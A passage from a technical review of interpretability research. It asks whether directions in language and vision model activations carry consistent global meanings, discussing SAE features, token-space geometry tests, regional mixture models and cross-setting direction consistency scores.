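Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations: the corpora occupy different regions of the space, similar sentences lie close together, and annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there.

A made-up example shows how the first two work together. Suppose Quora has a cluster of song questions at (5, 2) and a cluster of maths questions at (1, 4), while Wikipedia has battles at (4, −3) and biology at (0, −5). Along the direction (1, 0), the highest Quora sentences are about songs and the highest Wikipedia sentences are about battles. Along (0, 1), the highest Quora sentences are about maths and the highest Wikipedia sentences are again about battles. In each dataset, the top sentences along either direction share a topic, although neither direction represents any of these topics.

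The real corpora do lie apart, since a linear classifier could usually identify a sentence's corpus from the activation alone. To test whether closeness produces the patterns, the researchers compared each top sentence's similarities to the other top sentences with its similarities to its ten nearest neighbours in the whole space. They scored the overlap between these two sets of similarities from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. That difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0004), but both scores are low, so the result gives only modest support to their conclusion that the patterns come mainly from local geometry.

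A few odd sentences also take up many of the neurons' top-ten places. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric, full of nested quotation marks, was in the top ten for 56 neurons. The 1% of Quora sentences farthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places. But the illusion persisted when the researchers left out the farthest 1%, and even the farthest 10%.

At least one of the two annotators found a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets. Some annotators also found patterns much more readily than others. One recorded 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another recorded 40 in 25. The figure of 2.5 patterns per neuron is therefore imprecise. But this readiness to find patterns can't explain the whole effect, because the same annotators agreed on a pattern far more often for top sentences than for random ones.

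### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT might represent a concept such as maths:

- If maths is a *global concept*, there is a direction along which sentences about maths become more common from any starting point.
- If it is a *dataset-level concept*, such a direction exists, but it works only in the region that one corpus occupies.
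- If it is a *local concept*, sentences about maths form a cluster, and no direction leads to steadily more of them.

A dataset-level concept thus has a local direction, while a local concept has no direction at all.

To look for the first two kinds, they used individual words as stand-ins for concepts. They sorted each corpus by a neuron's activation, cut the sorted list into five equal groups and counted a word in each group. A neuron–word pair is monotonic if the count rises at every step or falls at every step. Five different counts can come in 120 orders, of which two are monotonic, so the chance rate in one corpus is 2/120, or 1.7%. They did this for the 915 words that appeared at least 100 times in every corpus. Multiplying the chance rate by itself gives the figures for several corpora:

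| Corpora in which the pair must be monotonic | Observed share of pairs | Chance rate |
|---|---|---|
| One | 22.7–29.6% | 1.7% |
| Two | 7.4–10.9% | 0.03% |
| Three | 3.0–4.2% | 0.0005% |
| All four | 1.9% | 0.000008% |

Most of the relationships in any one corpus failed to hold in all four, and this drop from over 20% to 1.9% seems to count against global directions. But 1.9% of roughly 700,000 pairs is about 13,000, and chance alone would produce fewer than one.

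A tougher comparison assumes that each corpus has its own directions, unrelated to those of the others. Given the rates observed in single corpora, about 0.06% of pairs would then rise in all four corpora or fall in all four. The actual figure was 1.6%, about 25 times higher. The criterion is also strict, since a single count out of order in one corpus disqualifies a pair. But the pairs are not independent, so a few underlying directions could account for many of the 13,000.

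The words involved were most often the quotation mark, "can", "is", "are" and "was", although "god" and "she" also made the top twenty. This is better evidence for global directions of grammar and style than of subject matter. In about a fifth of the pairs that were monotonic in both the novels and the question-answering passages, the word became more common along the neuron in one corpus and rarer in the other.

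### Mixed neurons or local meanings

Neuron 221's behavior has another possible explanation, which is consistent with the global view. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) attributes the BERT result to subtle polysemanticity, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated features. Suppose BERT has one global direction for questions about songs and another for dated events, and neuron 221's axis overlaps with both. Quora contains many questions about songs and Wikipedia contains many dated events, so the neuron would seem to have a different meaning in each corpus. On this account, the features are global, and the neuron was a poor choice of direction for finding them.

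*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) tries to avoid the problem by studying neurons that promote one specific next word, which should behave more consistently. The top examples for these neurons came from at least two parts of the Pile, a large collection of varied text. The paper acknowledges that a neuron could still activate most strongly in only one type of text.

SAEs provide a better test because they are built to separate such mixtures. If mixing were the only problem, a good SAE feature should respond to the same thing in every corpus.

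*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examined sparse autoencoder features in Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. A coffee feature at layer 18 activated on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and its activation grew as sentences became more closely related to coffee. But at layer 29, a feature labeled "references to coffee" also activated on "coffin". Another feature, labeled as relating to exposure to hazards or influential experiences, activated on "exposure" in a sentence about photography.

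These two failures probably come from inaccurate labels rather than local meaning. The first feature seems to respond to the letters "coff" and the second to the word "exposure", in any context. As with "mine" and "black" in Othello, a more accurate description makes the feature consistent. Ronge and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how many features have labels that fail in this way.

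*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), a study of image models, comes closer to the BERT design. It took 200 familiar images and two sets of 200 unfamiliar ones, and used a vision-language model to check whether the labels of the most active SAE features matched each image. The labels matched familiar images more often, and the gap was larger in later layers. The features might mean something different on unfamiliar images, or the SAE may have had no feature for the new content and used the nearest one.

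*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to reconstruct activations does not guarantee how its features behave outside the training data. A network may also have a direction from which a concept can be read even if the SAE has no feature for that concept. On a small image dataset, a linear classifier scored about 0.998 out of 1 from the original activations, while the best combination of SAE features scored 0.897, though the classifier and the SAEs did not have equivalent supervision.

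The choice of text matters for language models too. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) cites a refusal feature that researchers identified on chat-formatted data but that failed to generalise to web text.

### Features that tile a curve

Many SAE features respond to a small range of some quantity. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width, which requires tracking the number of characters since the last break. They found ten features for this count, each active over its own range. One covered roughly 35 to 55 characters and another 45 to 65, and the ranges got wider as the count increased. They compare the features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location.

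The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. The ten features divide this curve into overlapping stretches, and two or three neighbouring features together can reconstruct a point on it. The model also uses the curve. When the researchers replaced the part of an activation that represented 42 characters with the average for another count, they could change whether the model broke the line.

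A linear probe explained 98.5% of the variance in the count, so this case has a good reading direction for the whole range. But it has no single change direction, because the curve bends and the change direction at 20 characters differs from the one at 120. As the count goes from 35 to 55, the first feature's activation rises and then falls, so higher activation goes with a longer line in the first half of that range and a shorter line in the second.

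T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found similar hill-shaped features in open models from Meta and Google. One feature in Llama 3.1 peaked near 62 characters and one in Gemma 2 near 69. The pattern was less clean in GPT2, which predicts line breaks poorly. The tiling is not universal even in newer models. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar tested bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers. They found place-cell-like features where the model could work out the value from the token itself, but higher-dimensional or incoherent representations where it had to combine information across positions or extract meaning.

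Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied this more generally in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*. An SAE can *capture* a curve with a small group of features that are all active along its whole length and whose directions span the space it lies in. It can also *tile* the curve with features that each cover one stretch. They trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 and looked at concepts such as years, colours and days of the week. None captured the curves compactly. The features acted mostly as localised detectors, and many overlapped or were redundant. When the concept was years, most of the SAEs learned some features that carried information about the decade and others that responded to the last digit, activating for one year in every ten.

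Part of this may come from the SAE rather than the network. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained SAEs on artificial data shaped like a circle and found that the SAEs could slightly lower their training loss by covering the circle with more features. A network could therefore represent the days of the week in one fixed plane while an SAE splits them into seven separate directions.

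A localised detector can also have a global meaning. For instance, a feature that activates only on Wednesday may mean Wednesday in news, recipes and emails. Its meaning would be local if it represented something else in recipes. Bhalla and colleagues varied the day or the year within templates written for each concept. This shows how the features divide up a concept, but not whether they keep their meanings in other kinds of text.

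### Features that bind to one text

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) report features whose meaning seems to change from text to text. They studied *dense* features, which activate on more than a tenth of all tokens, in Google's Gemma 2 2B. These features reflect something in the model's own activations, though researchers had suspected they were by-products of SAE training. When Sun and colleagues removed the subspace that the features span and trained a new SAE on what was left, almost no dense features appeared.

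Dense features often come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Sun and colleagues call some pairs in the middle layers *context-binding*. In one text, one member of a pair was active on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two features separated healthcare from a press conference. The division was specific within each text, but no obvious concept covers both casino facts and healthcare.

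To test this, they had the model continue a text three times, once normally and once while pushing its activations towards each member of the pair. Another language model then judged which member's active passages each continuation resembled, or answered "unclear". For the eleven pairs that steered best, it answered "unclear" in 2–5% of cases when the passages came from the same text and in 53–80% when they came from other texts.

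Some of that gap is expected, since a continuation shares its subject with the text it continues. But a shared subject would not help the judge tell the two members of a pair apart, and for several pairs the steering reliably moved the continuation towards the intended member. This is the best evidence for context-dependent meaning among the SAE studies here, although it covers only a selected set of pairs in one small model.

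Sun and colleagues say that they cannot rule out a general property that is hard to put into words. They suggest that the pair works as a register for whichever concept is currently active. Its role would then be the same everywhere, and only its content would change. A label such as "casino" would still be wrong in nearly every other text.

### What the highest-scoring inputs leave out

A feature's top examples show only its highest activations, and it may respond to something else at lower ones. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* accepts that the Golden Gate Bridge label fits that feature at very high activations, but does not accept that the highest examples define the feature. A hill-shaped feature for line position is hard to recognise from its top examples, because what they have in common is their position on the line. T-Tech found that automatic labels for such features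 often sounded plausible but missed what the features track.

Top examples also can't show which inputs should have activated a feature but didn't. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for these misses by having a language model write new texts similar to a feature's known examples. Of 1,347 features in Gemma 2 2B that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 activated on at most half of their new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. In a blind comparison, people rated 79% of the missed texts indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of texts that had activated it.

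One known cause is that a specific feature activates in place of a general one. A maths feature might not activate on algebra because the SAE has a separate algebra feature. Most features did well on the test, which favours the view that they are consistent. But the new texts imitated examples from a single corpus, and the study left out rare features and those that needed a long context, so it provides little evidence about distant regions.

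*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* points out that grading features by their activations also assumes that each feature has a single meaning, which Smith doubted.

The inputs that activate a feature don't determine its effect on the output. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes what activated each of 215 features in Gemma 2 2B and which words became more likely when the feature was amplified. The activating inputs and the promoted words expressed the same concept for only 29.3% of the features. For 63.7%, they expressed different but clearly connected concepts. One such feature responded to tourism and promoted destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. For the remaining 7%, the researchers could not establish a connection, as with a feature that responded to "progress" and promoted British forms such as "whilst".

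Such differences are expected in a model that predicts the next word, because a feature can be useful by responding to one thing and promoting what tends to follow it. They are not evidence of local meaning, since the tourism feature might promote destinations in every text. Testing that would require intervening on the feature in many contexts, for example by removing it.

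## Tests of shape and models built from regions

Researchers can also study how points are arranged in activation space without first labelling any directions. If the points form pieces of different dimension, or if each region needs its own set of directions, it becomes more plausible that directions have local meanings.

### Counting a token's neighbours

A *manifold* is a space that looks flat up close and has the same dimension throughout, like a line or the surface of a ball. Robinson and colleagues test for one by counting the neighbours of each token's input vector within different distances. Suppose a token has 100 neighbours within a distance of 3 and 400 within a distance of 6. Doubling the distance multiplies the count by four, as it would on a surface, so the estimated dimension is 2. If there are 1,600 neighbours within a distance of 12, the estimate stays at 2, but if there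 are 3,200, the second doubling multiplies the count by eight and the estimate rises to 3.

The full test has three steps:

1. Measure the distance between every pair of tokens.
2. For each token, plot the logarithm of the neighbour count against the logarithm of the distance. The slope of this line is the local dimension.
3. Look for a significant change of slope (p < 0.001) at distances too short for gentle curvature to explain it.

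On a manifold the slope should stay constant over these distances, so a change in either direction rejects the manifold hypothesis. But a fall could have a fairly harmless cause, as with a long, narrow ribbon, which looks two-dimensional up close and one-dimensional from further away, so its slope falls from 2 to 1. The researchers therefore added a test for a *fibre bundle*, a smooth structure with two scales like the ribbon's. Its slope can fall with distance but never rise, so a rise rejects both hypotheses.

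In GPT2, for example, the line for "#" has a single slope of about 53. The line for "$" bends at distances of 3.8 and 4.0, although neither bend is significant at the 0.001 level. These are the results for all tokens in four models:

| Model | Tokens | Reject a manifold | Also reject a fibre bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 50,257 | 68 (0.14%) | 19 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 (0.10%) | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 (0.12%) | 3 |
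| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 (0.11%) | 0 |

Only about one token in a thousand fails the test. At a threshold of 0.001, with no correction for the number of tokens, chance would produce about 50 rejections each in GPT2 and Pythia and 32 in each of the other two models. Robinson and colleagues say that their p-values account for multiple testing. Even if they did not, the most extreme token in each model would still be significant. For the GPT2 token "Xan", p is 2.8 × 10⁻⁸, and the probability of getting a value that low by chance anywhere among 50,257 tokens is about 0.14%. The tokens that pass aren't evidence of smoothness, because the test may have missed an irregularity.

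The spread of dimensions is better evidence against a single manifold. At short distances, a quarter of GPT2's tokens have an estimated dimension of 20 or less, and another quarter have 531 or more. But the estimates depend heavily on the distances used. GPT2's median falls from 389 at short distances to 14 at longer ones, and Llemma's falls from 4,096, the dimension of the whole space, to 11. In their 2024 study, Robinson and colleagues noticed that the nearest hundred or so tokens in Llemma were all equally far from the tokens they plotted, possibly because of rounding. They left such neighbours out of their estimates and got a median of about 10 for Llemma's non-numeric tokens. *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* (2025) likewise describes Llemma's token space as made up of strata of at most 14 dimensions.

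The 2024 method also assumes that tokens are spread roughly evenly. Suppose they lie on a flat sheet but crowd into a ring around one token. The neighbour count and the slope both rise sharply once the distance reaches the ring, even though the sheet is two-dimensional everywhere. A bend in the line can therefore come from crowding rather than a join between strata.

### From strata to meaning

The idea that token space is stratified comes mainly from the 2024 study. In GPT2 the lines bend visibly, and local dimension changes abruptly between neighbouring parts of a two-dimensional map of the tokens.

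The pieces partly correspond to kinds of token. In GPT2, the low-dimensional tokens include most tokens containing digits and many whole words related to dates and current events. Word fragments become more common as the dimension rises. In Llemma and Mistral, non-printing characters form a small low-dimensional group. Lee et al. (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, also found that tokens with lower local dimension often belong to clusters with a coherent meaning. These findings describe which tokens lie together, but not what changes along any direction within a group.

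Robinson and colleagues link the test more directly to meaning by suggesting that a word with several meanings may sit at an irregular point, perhaps because different parts of the space meet there. Their examples are "affect" and "monitor", which can each be a noun or a verb, and "aunder", part of "launder", which can apply to clothes or money. But "Malaysian" and "Thankfully" also fail the fibre bundle test, and they have no obvious second meaning. Supporting the idea would require showing that ambiguous words fail the test more often than other words do.

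The differences between models are also evidence against ambiguity as the main cause. Llemma and Mistral have the same vocabulary, but no English word appears on both lists of irregular tokens. If ambiguity caused most of the irregularities, "monitor" should be as irregular in Llemma as in Mistral. The irregularities seem to depend more on how each model was trained.

The test also can't detect a meaning that varies with context, because it uses the vectors that enter the first layer, before the model has used the surrounding words. At that stage "monitor" has the same vector in "a computer monitor" and "monitor the patient". The earlier example of the sheet and thread showed that a direction's meaning can also change within a stratum or stay the same across a join.

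Some of the conclusions about behaviour go beyond what the geometry shows. The 2024 study argues that GPT2 is bad at arithmetic because its numeric tokens lie close together, so a continuous network will tend to treat them as interchangeable. But a continuous function can separate close points. Multiplying by 100, for example, moves points 0.01 apart to a distance of 1. Robinson and colleagues also expect prompts with irregular tokens to produce less stable answers, but leave the experiments to future work.

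*Unraveling the Localized Latents* (2025) proposes that strata could correspond to subject areas, concepts or how predictable a text is. In *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game* (2025), the local dimension of a game-playing transformer's activations generally spiked before the player reached a coin. To explain this, the paper conjectures that different strata represent different courses of play and meet at such moments. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that each small neighbourhood of related meanings is close to a smooth surface, which allows it to use local directions without claiming that they apply elsewhere.

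### A separate set of directions for each region

To connect regions with meaning, researchers have to look deeper in the network, where activations reflect context. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, modelled activations from the residual streams of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B with a *mixture of factor analysers*. It approximates each activation x as

x ≈ μₖ + Wₖz.

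Here k is the region that best accounts for x, and μₖ is its centre. The columns of the matrix Wₖ are region k's ten directions, and z contains ten numbers that measure how far x lies from the centre along each of them. Each region has its own centre and directions, whereas an SAE builds every activation from one shared dictionary.

Rotating the ten columns within the subspace they span, and adjusting z to match, gives exactly the same fit. The mixture therefore identifies a local subspace for each region, but not ten individual local features within it.

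Shafran and colleagues trained 12 mixtures, each on 100 million activations from the Pile. The mixtures had 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions and covered two layers of each model. The researchers started from the centres of ordinary clusters and adjusted all the parameters to make the activations as probable as possible.

GPT-5-mini then labelled a sample of regions based on their most typical texts. *Narrow* regions contained one word or pattern, such as "National" in different contexts, while *broad* regions covered a theme such as film genres. In Gemma, narrow regions became more common as the number of regions increased, but Llama's regions remained mostly broad even when there were 32,000. The researchers suggest that Gemma's activations cluster more by token and Llama's more by meaning, perhaps because the models have different architectures.

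GPT-5-mini labelled the directions inside a region by comparing the 12 texts at each end of a column of Wₖ. Directions in broad regions more often tracked meaning, and those in narrow regions more often tracked grammar or form. GPT-5-mini could answer that there was no pattern but rarely did. That is weak evidence that the columns represent concepts, because annotators in the BERT study found patterns in most random directions too, and these columns are one of many equally good choices. Human annotators also agreed only modestly on these labels (a mean kappa of 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

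A single concept often covers several regions. For each of 670 regions from the 8,000-region mixtures, GPT-5-mini judged whether the three nearest regions had the same theme. At least one shared the theme in 61% of cases, and all three did in 20%. One neighbourhood covered emotions, with separate regions for happiness and surprise. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for locating concepts in activations, represents each concept by its single best region when it evaluates this kind of mixture, which could miss much of a concept like emotion.

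At 32,000 regions, the mixture had a lower reconstruction error than the SAE at two of the four layers and a higher error at the other two. Its largest advantage was at layer 8 of Llama, where its error was 0.004 and the SAE's was 0.023. But replacing each activation with the nearest cluster centre gave an error of 0.005 there, so this SAE may fit that layer unusually badly. The mixture also has many more vectors than the SAEs. It has 11 per region, or 352,000 in total, while the SAEs have about 65,000 features for Gemma and 131,000 for Llama. However, the mixture uses only a few of its vectors for each activation.

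### Finding the part that stores a fact

Shafran and colleagues also tested whether the mixture could locate information that the models use. One set of tasks, RAVEL, concerns facts about places, such as a city's continent. Researchers replace the part of one city's activation that supposedly stores the fact with the same part of another city's activation, then check whether the model's answer changes to match the second city. The other task, MCQA, applies the same test to the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question.

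The comparison methods all use the same directions for every input. PCA takes the directions along which activations vary most. DAS uses the tasks' correct answers to search for a single subspace that stores the information. The scores are percentages:

| Model and task | PCA | SAE | Mixture | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
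| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, MCQA | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama, MCQA | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

The mixture beats the SAE on every task, but the researchers trained new mixtures on the benchmark's own examples, while the SAEs had learned from general text. DAS, which uses one global subspace, has the best score on six of the eight tasks. Its success is limited to data like the benchmark's, but it shows that these tasks do not require regional directions.

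In a control for RAVEL, reported in the appendix, Shafran and colleagues fitted a single factor analyser, which has one centre and one set of directions for all inputs. It matched the mixture's score, so dividing the space into regions added nothing on these tasks either.

On MCQA, the single analyser scored only about 35% in both models. The researchers concluded that more complex tasks require locality, but the low score looks more like the result of too few directions than evidence that directions are local. The single analyser had 25 or 50 directions in total, while the mixture had that many in each of 100 or more regions. PCA, which also uses one set of directions for every input, scored 77.9% on Gemma and 74.3% on Llama, and it beat the mixture on Llama.

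### Moving towards a point or adding a vector

The steering comparison has a different problem. To steer with an SAE feature, the researchers added a multiple of its vector to the activation. To steer with a region, they moved the activation part of the way towards the region's centre:

(1 − α)x + αμₖ.

Suppose x is (4, 0), the centre μₖ is (0, 4) and α is 0.5. The result is (2, 2), whereas adding half the centre's vector would give (4, 2). Moving towards the centre removes half of the original activation. The change, α(μₖ − x), depends on the starting activation, so it differs between texts. At α = 1, every text would end up with the same activation. This kind of steering can work even if no direction has a consistent effect.

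In the main test, the researchers had the models continue the words "I think that" while steering them with one region or feature at a time, from random samples of 250 per layer. GPT-4o-mini rated each continuation from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how well it expressed the intended concept. The researchers combined the two ratings and kept the best steering strength for each region or feature. The median score for regions was about twice that for SAE features on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, except at layer 8 of Llama. Regions scored higher because their continuations expressed the concept more strongly, though they were slightly less fluent on average. Writing the concept into the prompt worked better than either method.

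An appendix reports both kinds of intervention on Gemma's layer 18, using separate samples of 100 regions and features:

| Steer with | Add a vector | Move towards a point |
|---|---|---|
| Region centre | 0.124 | 0.24 |
| SAE feature | 0.195 | 0.177 |

SAE features scored higher when both methods added a vector, and region centres scored higher when both moved towards a point, so much of the regions' advantage depends on the intervention. Neither comparison is entirely fair. A region's centre includes whatever all activations have in common, and adding that shared part again does nothing for the concept. An SAE feature is a direction, so it gives no natural point to move towards. A better test would subtract the average of all activations from each centre before adding it, and would give each SAE feature a target point, such as the average activation of the texts that activate it.

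### How global directions can produce regions

A clear advantage for the regional model would still be compatible with global directions. Suppose a network has 20 features, each with one fixed vector, and every text contains exactly three of them. There are 1,140 possible combinations, so the activations could form as many as 1,140 clusters. The cluster for French recipes would lie near the sum of the French and recipe vectors, and the one for English recipes near the sum of the English and recipe vectors. A mixture model could fit each cluster well, even though only 20 directions produced them all.

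If this explanation is right, the step from the centre for English recipes to the centre for French recipes should match the step from English news to French news, which researchers could check. If the steps are unrelated, the directions behind the clusters are probably local.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, tested the mixture on artificial data with known global parts. Each data point was the sum of points from a few simple shapes, such as circles and spheres, each lying in its own fixed subspace. The mixture recovered only 38% of the variation in the individual parts, compared with 53% for a standard SAE. It did worse because it assigns each point to one region, or averages between regions when the assignment is uncertain, and so can't represent two parts present together. When Fel and colleagues added the contributions of the mixture's subspaces instead,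 recovery rose to 88%, which shows that the mixture had largely found the right global subspaces.

The data were additive by design, so this does not show that Llama's activations are additive, but it does show that regions found by a mixture can be parts of a global sum. Fel and colleagues' own method, which adds points from a few shared subspaces, recovered 93–97%. They also applied it to real image models. In InceptionV1, one subspace covered curves at every orientation, whereas individual neurons and SAE features each responded to a narrow range. In DINOv3, another subspace tracked brightness across 12 computer-rendered models as the simulated sun moved. In both cases, a multi-dimensional feature kept the same subspace in different settings.

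To separate the explanations for language models, researchers could test whether a direction from one region has the same effect in others. In Llama's region for "National", one direction promotes words about sport, such as "League" and "Hockey", while another promotes "Committee" and "Congress". Researchers could add the sport direction, at a fixed length, to activations from many other regions, and compare its effect with that of each region's own best direction for sport and with that of random directions of the same length. The added direction should promote sport words about as well as the region's own direction if its meaning is global, but little better than a random direction if its meaning is local.

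Shafran and colleagues report that adding a region's directions often promoted the expected subtopic even when the starting activation was outside that region. They present this as qualitative evidence from selected examples, without the comparison directions, but it suggests that the directions keep their effect outside their own region.

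## The same change measured in different settings

Researchers can compare regions more directly by choosing one concept, measuring how activations move when that concept changes in each of several settings, and checking whether the directions of change match.

Sonthalia and colleagues did this with 46 vision encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a vector. They examined only that final vector. For number, one of their ten concepts, they gave each encoder images of two and of three in four settings: handwritten digits, raised fingers, patterns of dots and computer-drawn spheres. A handwritten 3 looks very different from three raised fingers, so an encoder could easily represent the step from two to three differently in each setting. The other concepts were age (on faces and hands), the difference between a dog and a horse (in styles such as photographs and sketches), and seven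 attributes such as cleanliness (in carpets, kitchens, pools and rooms).

### Pairs, scores and a baseline

True counterfactual pairs of images are hard to find because a handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3 usually differ in slant and stroke width as well as in number. Sonthalia and colleagues therefore took 100 twos and 100 threes from each setting and paired each two with a three so that the total distance between the paired images' vectors was as small as possible. They assumed that images with similar vectors are alike in most respects other than number.

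How the images are paired does not change the average direction. Each image belongs to exactly one pair, so the average difference between partners is always the average three minus the average two. Bad matches make the individual differences longer and more scattered. A systematic difference between the two groups is more serious. If people tend to photograph dirty kitchens in dimmer light than clean ones, the direction for dirt will include dimness under any pairing.

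The *direction consistency* score measures how well the differences in one setting line up with the average difference from another:

DC(A, B) = the average, over pairs in B, of cos(Δ, v_A)

Here Δ is the difference between the two images in a pair, and v_A is the average difference in setting A. When A and B are the same setting, the calculation leaves the pair it is scoring out of the average. These are the scores for one CLIP model, which learned from images with captions:

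| Direction estimated from | Dots | Fingers | Digits | Spheres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Fingers | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Digits | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| Spheres | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.72 |

As a baseline, Sonthalia and colleagues replaced the matched pairs with random pairs of the concept's images. Random differences point in no consistent direction, so the baseline is close to 0. They counted a score as significant if it exceeded the baseline in a one-sided t-test, with p below 0.05 divided by the number of scores in the grid (16 for four settings).

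The *fragmentation score* is the share of scores between different settings that fail this test. All 12 passed in the CLIP grid, so its fragmentation was 0. In a vision transformer trained on labelled images, the scores within each setting were also well above the baseline, at 0.45 to 0.59, but 8 of the 12 scores between settings failed, so its fragmentation was 0.67. For cleanliness, fragmentation was 0.92 in the same transformer and 0.08 in CLIP.

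### Results across 46 models

| Change | Significant within a setting | Significant across settings |
|---|---|---|
| Dog → horse | 100% | 99.3% |
| Young → old | 100% | 94.6% |
| Foggy → sunny | 99.6% | 85.5% |
| Ancient → modern | 100% | 81.7% |
| Bright → dark | 99.5% | 77.2% |
| Ripe → unripe | 100% | 68.5% |
| Clean → dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| Two → three | 100% | 46.9% |
| Cooked → raw | 97.8% | 44.7% |
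| Dry → wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |
| All | 99.1% | 52.2% |

The near-perfect results within settings come from an easy test. A model passes if its average vector for threes differs reliably from its average for twos, which should be true of almost any model that can tell them apart. The results across settings are more informative, and they vary widely by concept. Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that directions carry over when the visual cue stays the same. A horse keeps its shape in a sketch, and wrinkles indicate age on hands as well as faces. Wetness has no constant cue, since it might appear as a shine on a road but as matted fur on a dog.

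Sample size may explain part of the variation. The dog and horse comparison had about 151 images per animal in each style, while the attributes had only 30 images per value in each setting, so the attribute tests were more likely to miss a weak alignment. But foggy → sunny reached 85.5% with 30 images, while two → three reached only 46.9% with 100 images, so sample size can't be the main reason.

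### How much the settings share

A score can be significant but still tiny. In the transformer trained on labels, the four significant scores for number between settings were only 0.03 to 0.05. Counting these as shared makes the model's directions look less fragmented than they are.

Scores can also be low when the average directions agree fairly well, because individual differences are noisy. In CLIP, the differences between finger images have a cosine similarity of 0.74 with their own average. The digit direction scores 0.26 on fingers, and dividing by 0.74 gives a cosine similarity of about 0.35 between the two average directions. In reverse, the finger direction scores 0.23 on digits, and dividing by the digits' own 0.66 also gives about 0.35. The same correction gives about 0.4 for dots and spheres in CLIP, and 0.7 in SigLIP, a related model. In the transformer trained on labels, it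 gives less than 0.1 for dots and fingers.

CLIP's four directions for two → three are therefore neither the same nor unrelated. Suppose each change is the sum of a common vector s and a vector d specific to the setting, with all of these perpendicular to one another and every d equally long. The cosine similarity between the changes in two settings is then

‖s‖² / (‖s‖² + ‖d‖²).

At a cosine similarity of 0.35, the common part accounts for 35% of each change's squared length. After the correction, the average cosine similarity across the six pairs of settings in CLIP is about 0.29. Scaling the four average directions to equal length and adding them gives a vector whose cosine similarity with each of them averages about 0.7, compared with 0.5 if they were all perpendicular.

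Two directions can be related and still fail the test. In MAE, a model trained to fill in hidden parts of images, the cleanliness direction from carpets scored 0.38 on kitchens, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.55 between the average directions. But the cleanliness direction from kitchens failed the test on carpets, where the differences are noisier. The test is also one-sided, so it does not distinguish a reversed direction from an unrelated one.

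### Stronger directions and transfer

Models with higher scores within settings also tended to have higher scores across them. Sonthalia and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, which compares how the two scores order each pair of models and is 1 if the orders always agree. It ranged from 0.38 to 0.89 for the ten concepts. For two → three it was 0.68, which means that the model with the higher score within settings also had the higher score across settings in about 84% of pairs.

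Some of this correlation is built into the measure, because less noise in the individual differences raises both scores even if the average directions are no closer together. But that can't explain all of it, because from CLIP to SigLIP the average score for number rises by about 12% within settings (from 0.66 to 0.74) and by about 60% across them (from 0.19 to 0.31). Captions might help, since people write "three" for both fingers and digits, but the models also differ in other ways, and Sonthalia and colleagues do not claim to have found a cause.

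They also tested whether a direction from one setting could classify images in another. They subtracted the new setting's average vector, estimated from five images of each class, and classified each image by the sign of its dot product with the direction. Models with more global linearity tended to do better (τ = 0.77 for number, 0.66 for cleanliness and 0.53 for foggy → sunny). This is reassuring but mostly follows from the scores, because a direction that aligns with the differences in a new setting will usually put that setting's two classes in the right order. Subtracting the new average also sets a new threshold, which a probe would lack without examples from the new setting.

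Poor transfer here would not rule out a global reading direction, because each direction came from one setting, and the earlier example with e₁ and e₂ showed that a single probe can read a concept from perpendicular changes. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) measures the two properties separately. Its parallelism score measures whether a change has a consistent direction across pairs of conditions. A separate test trains a classifier on three of the four conditions for each answer and scores it on the remaining ones.

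### Numbers and categories in language models

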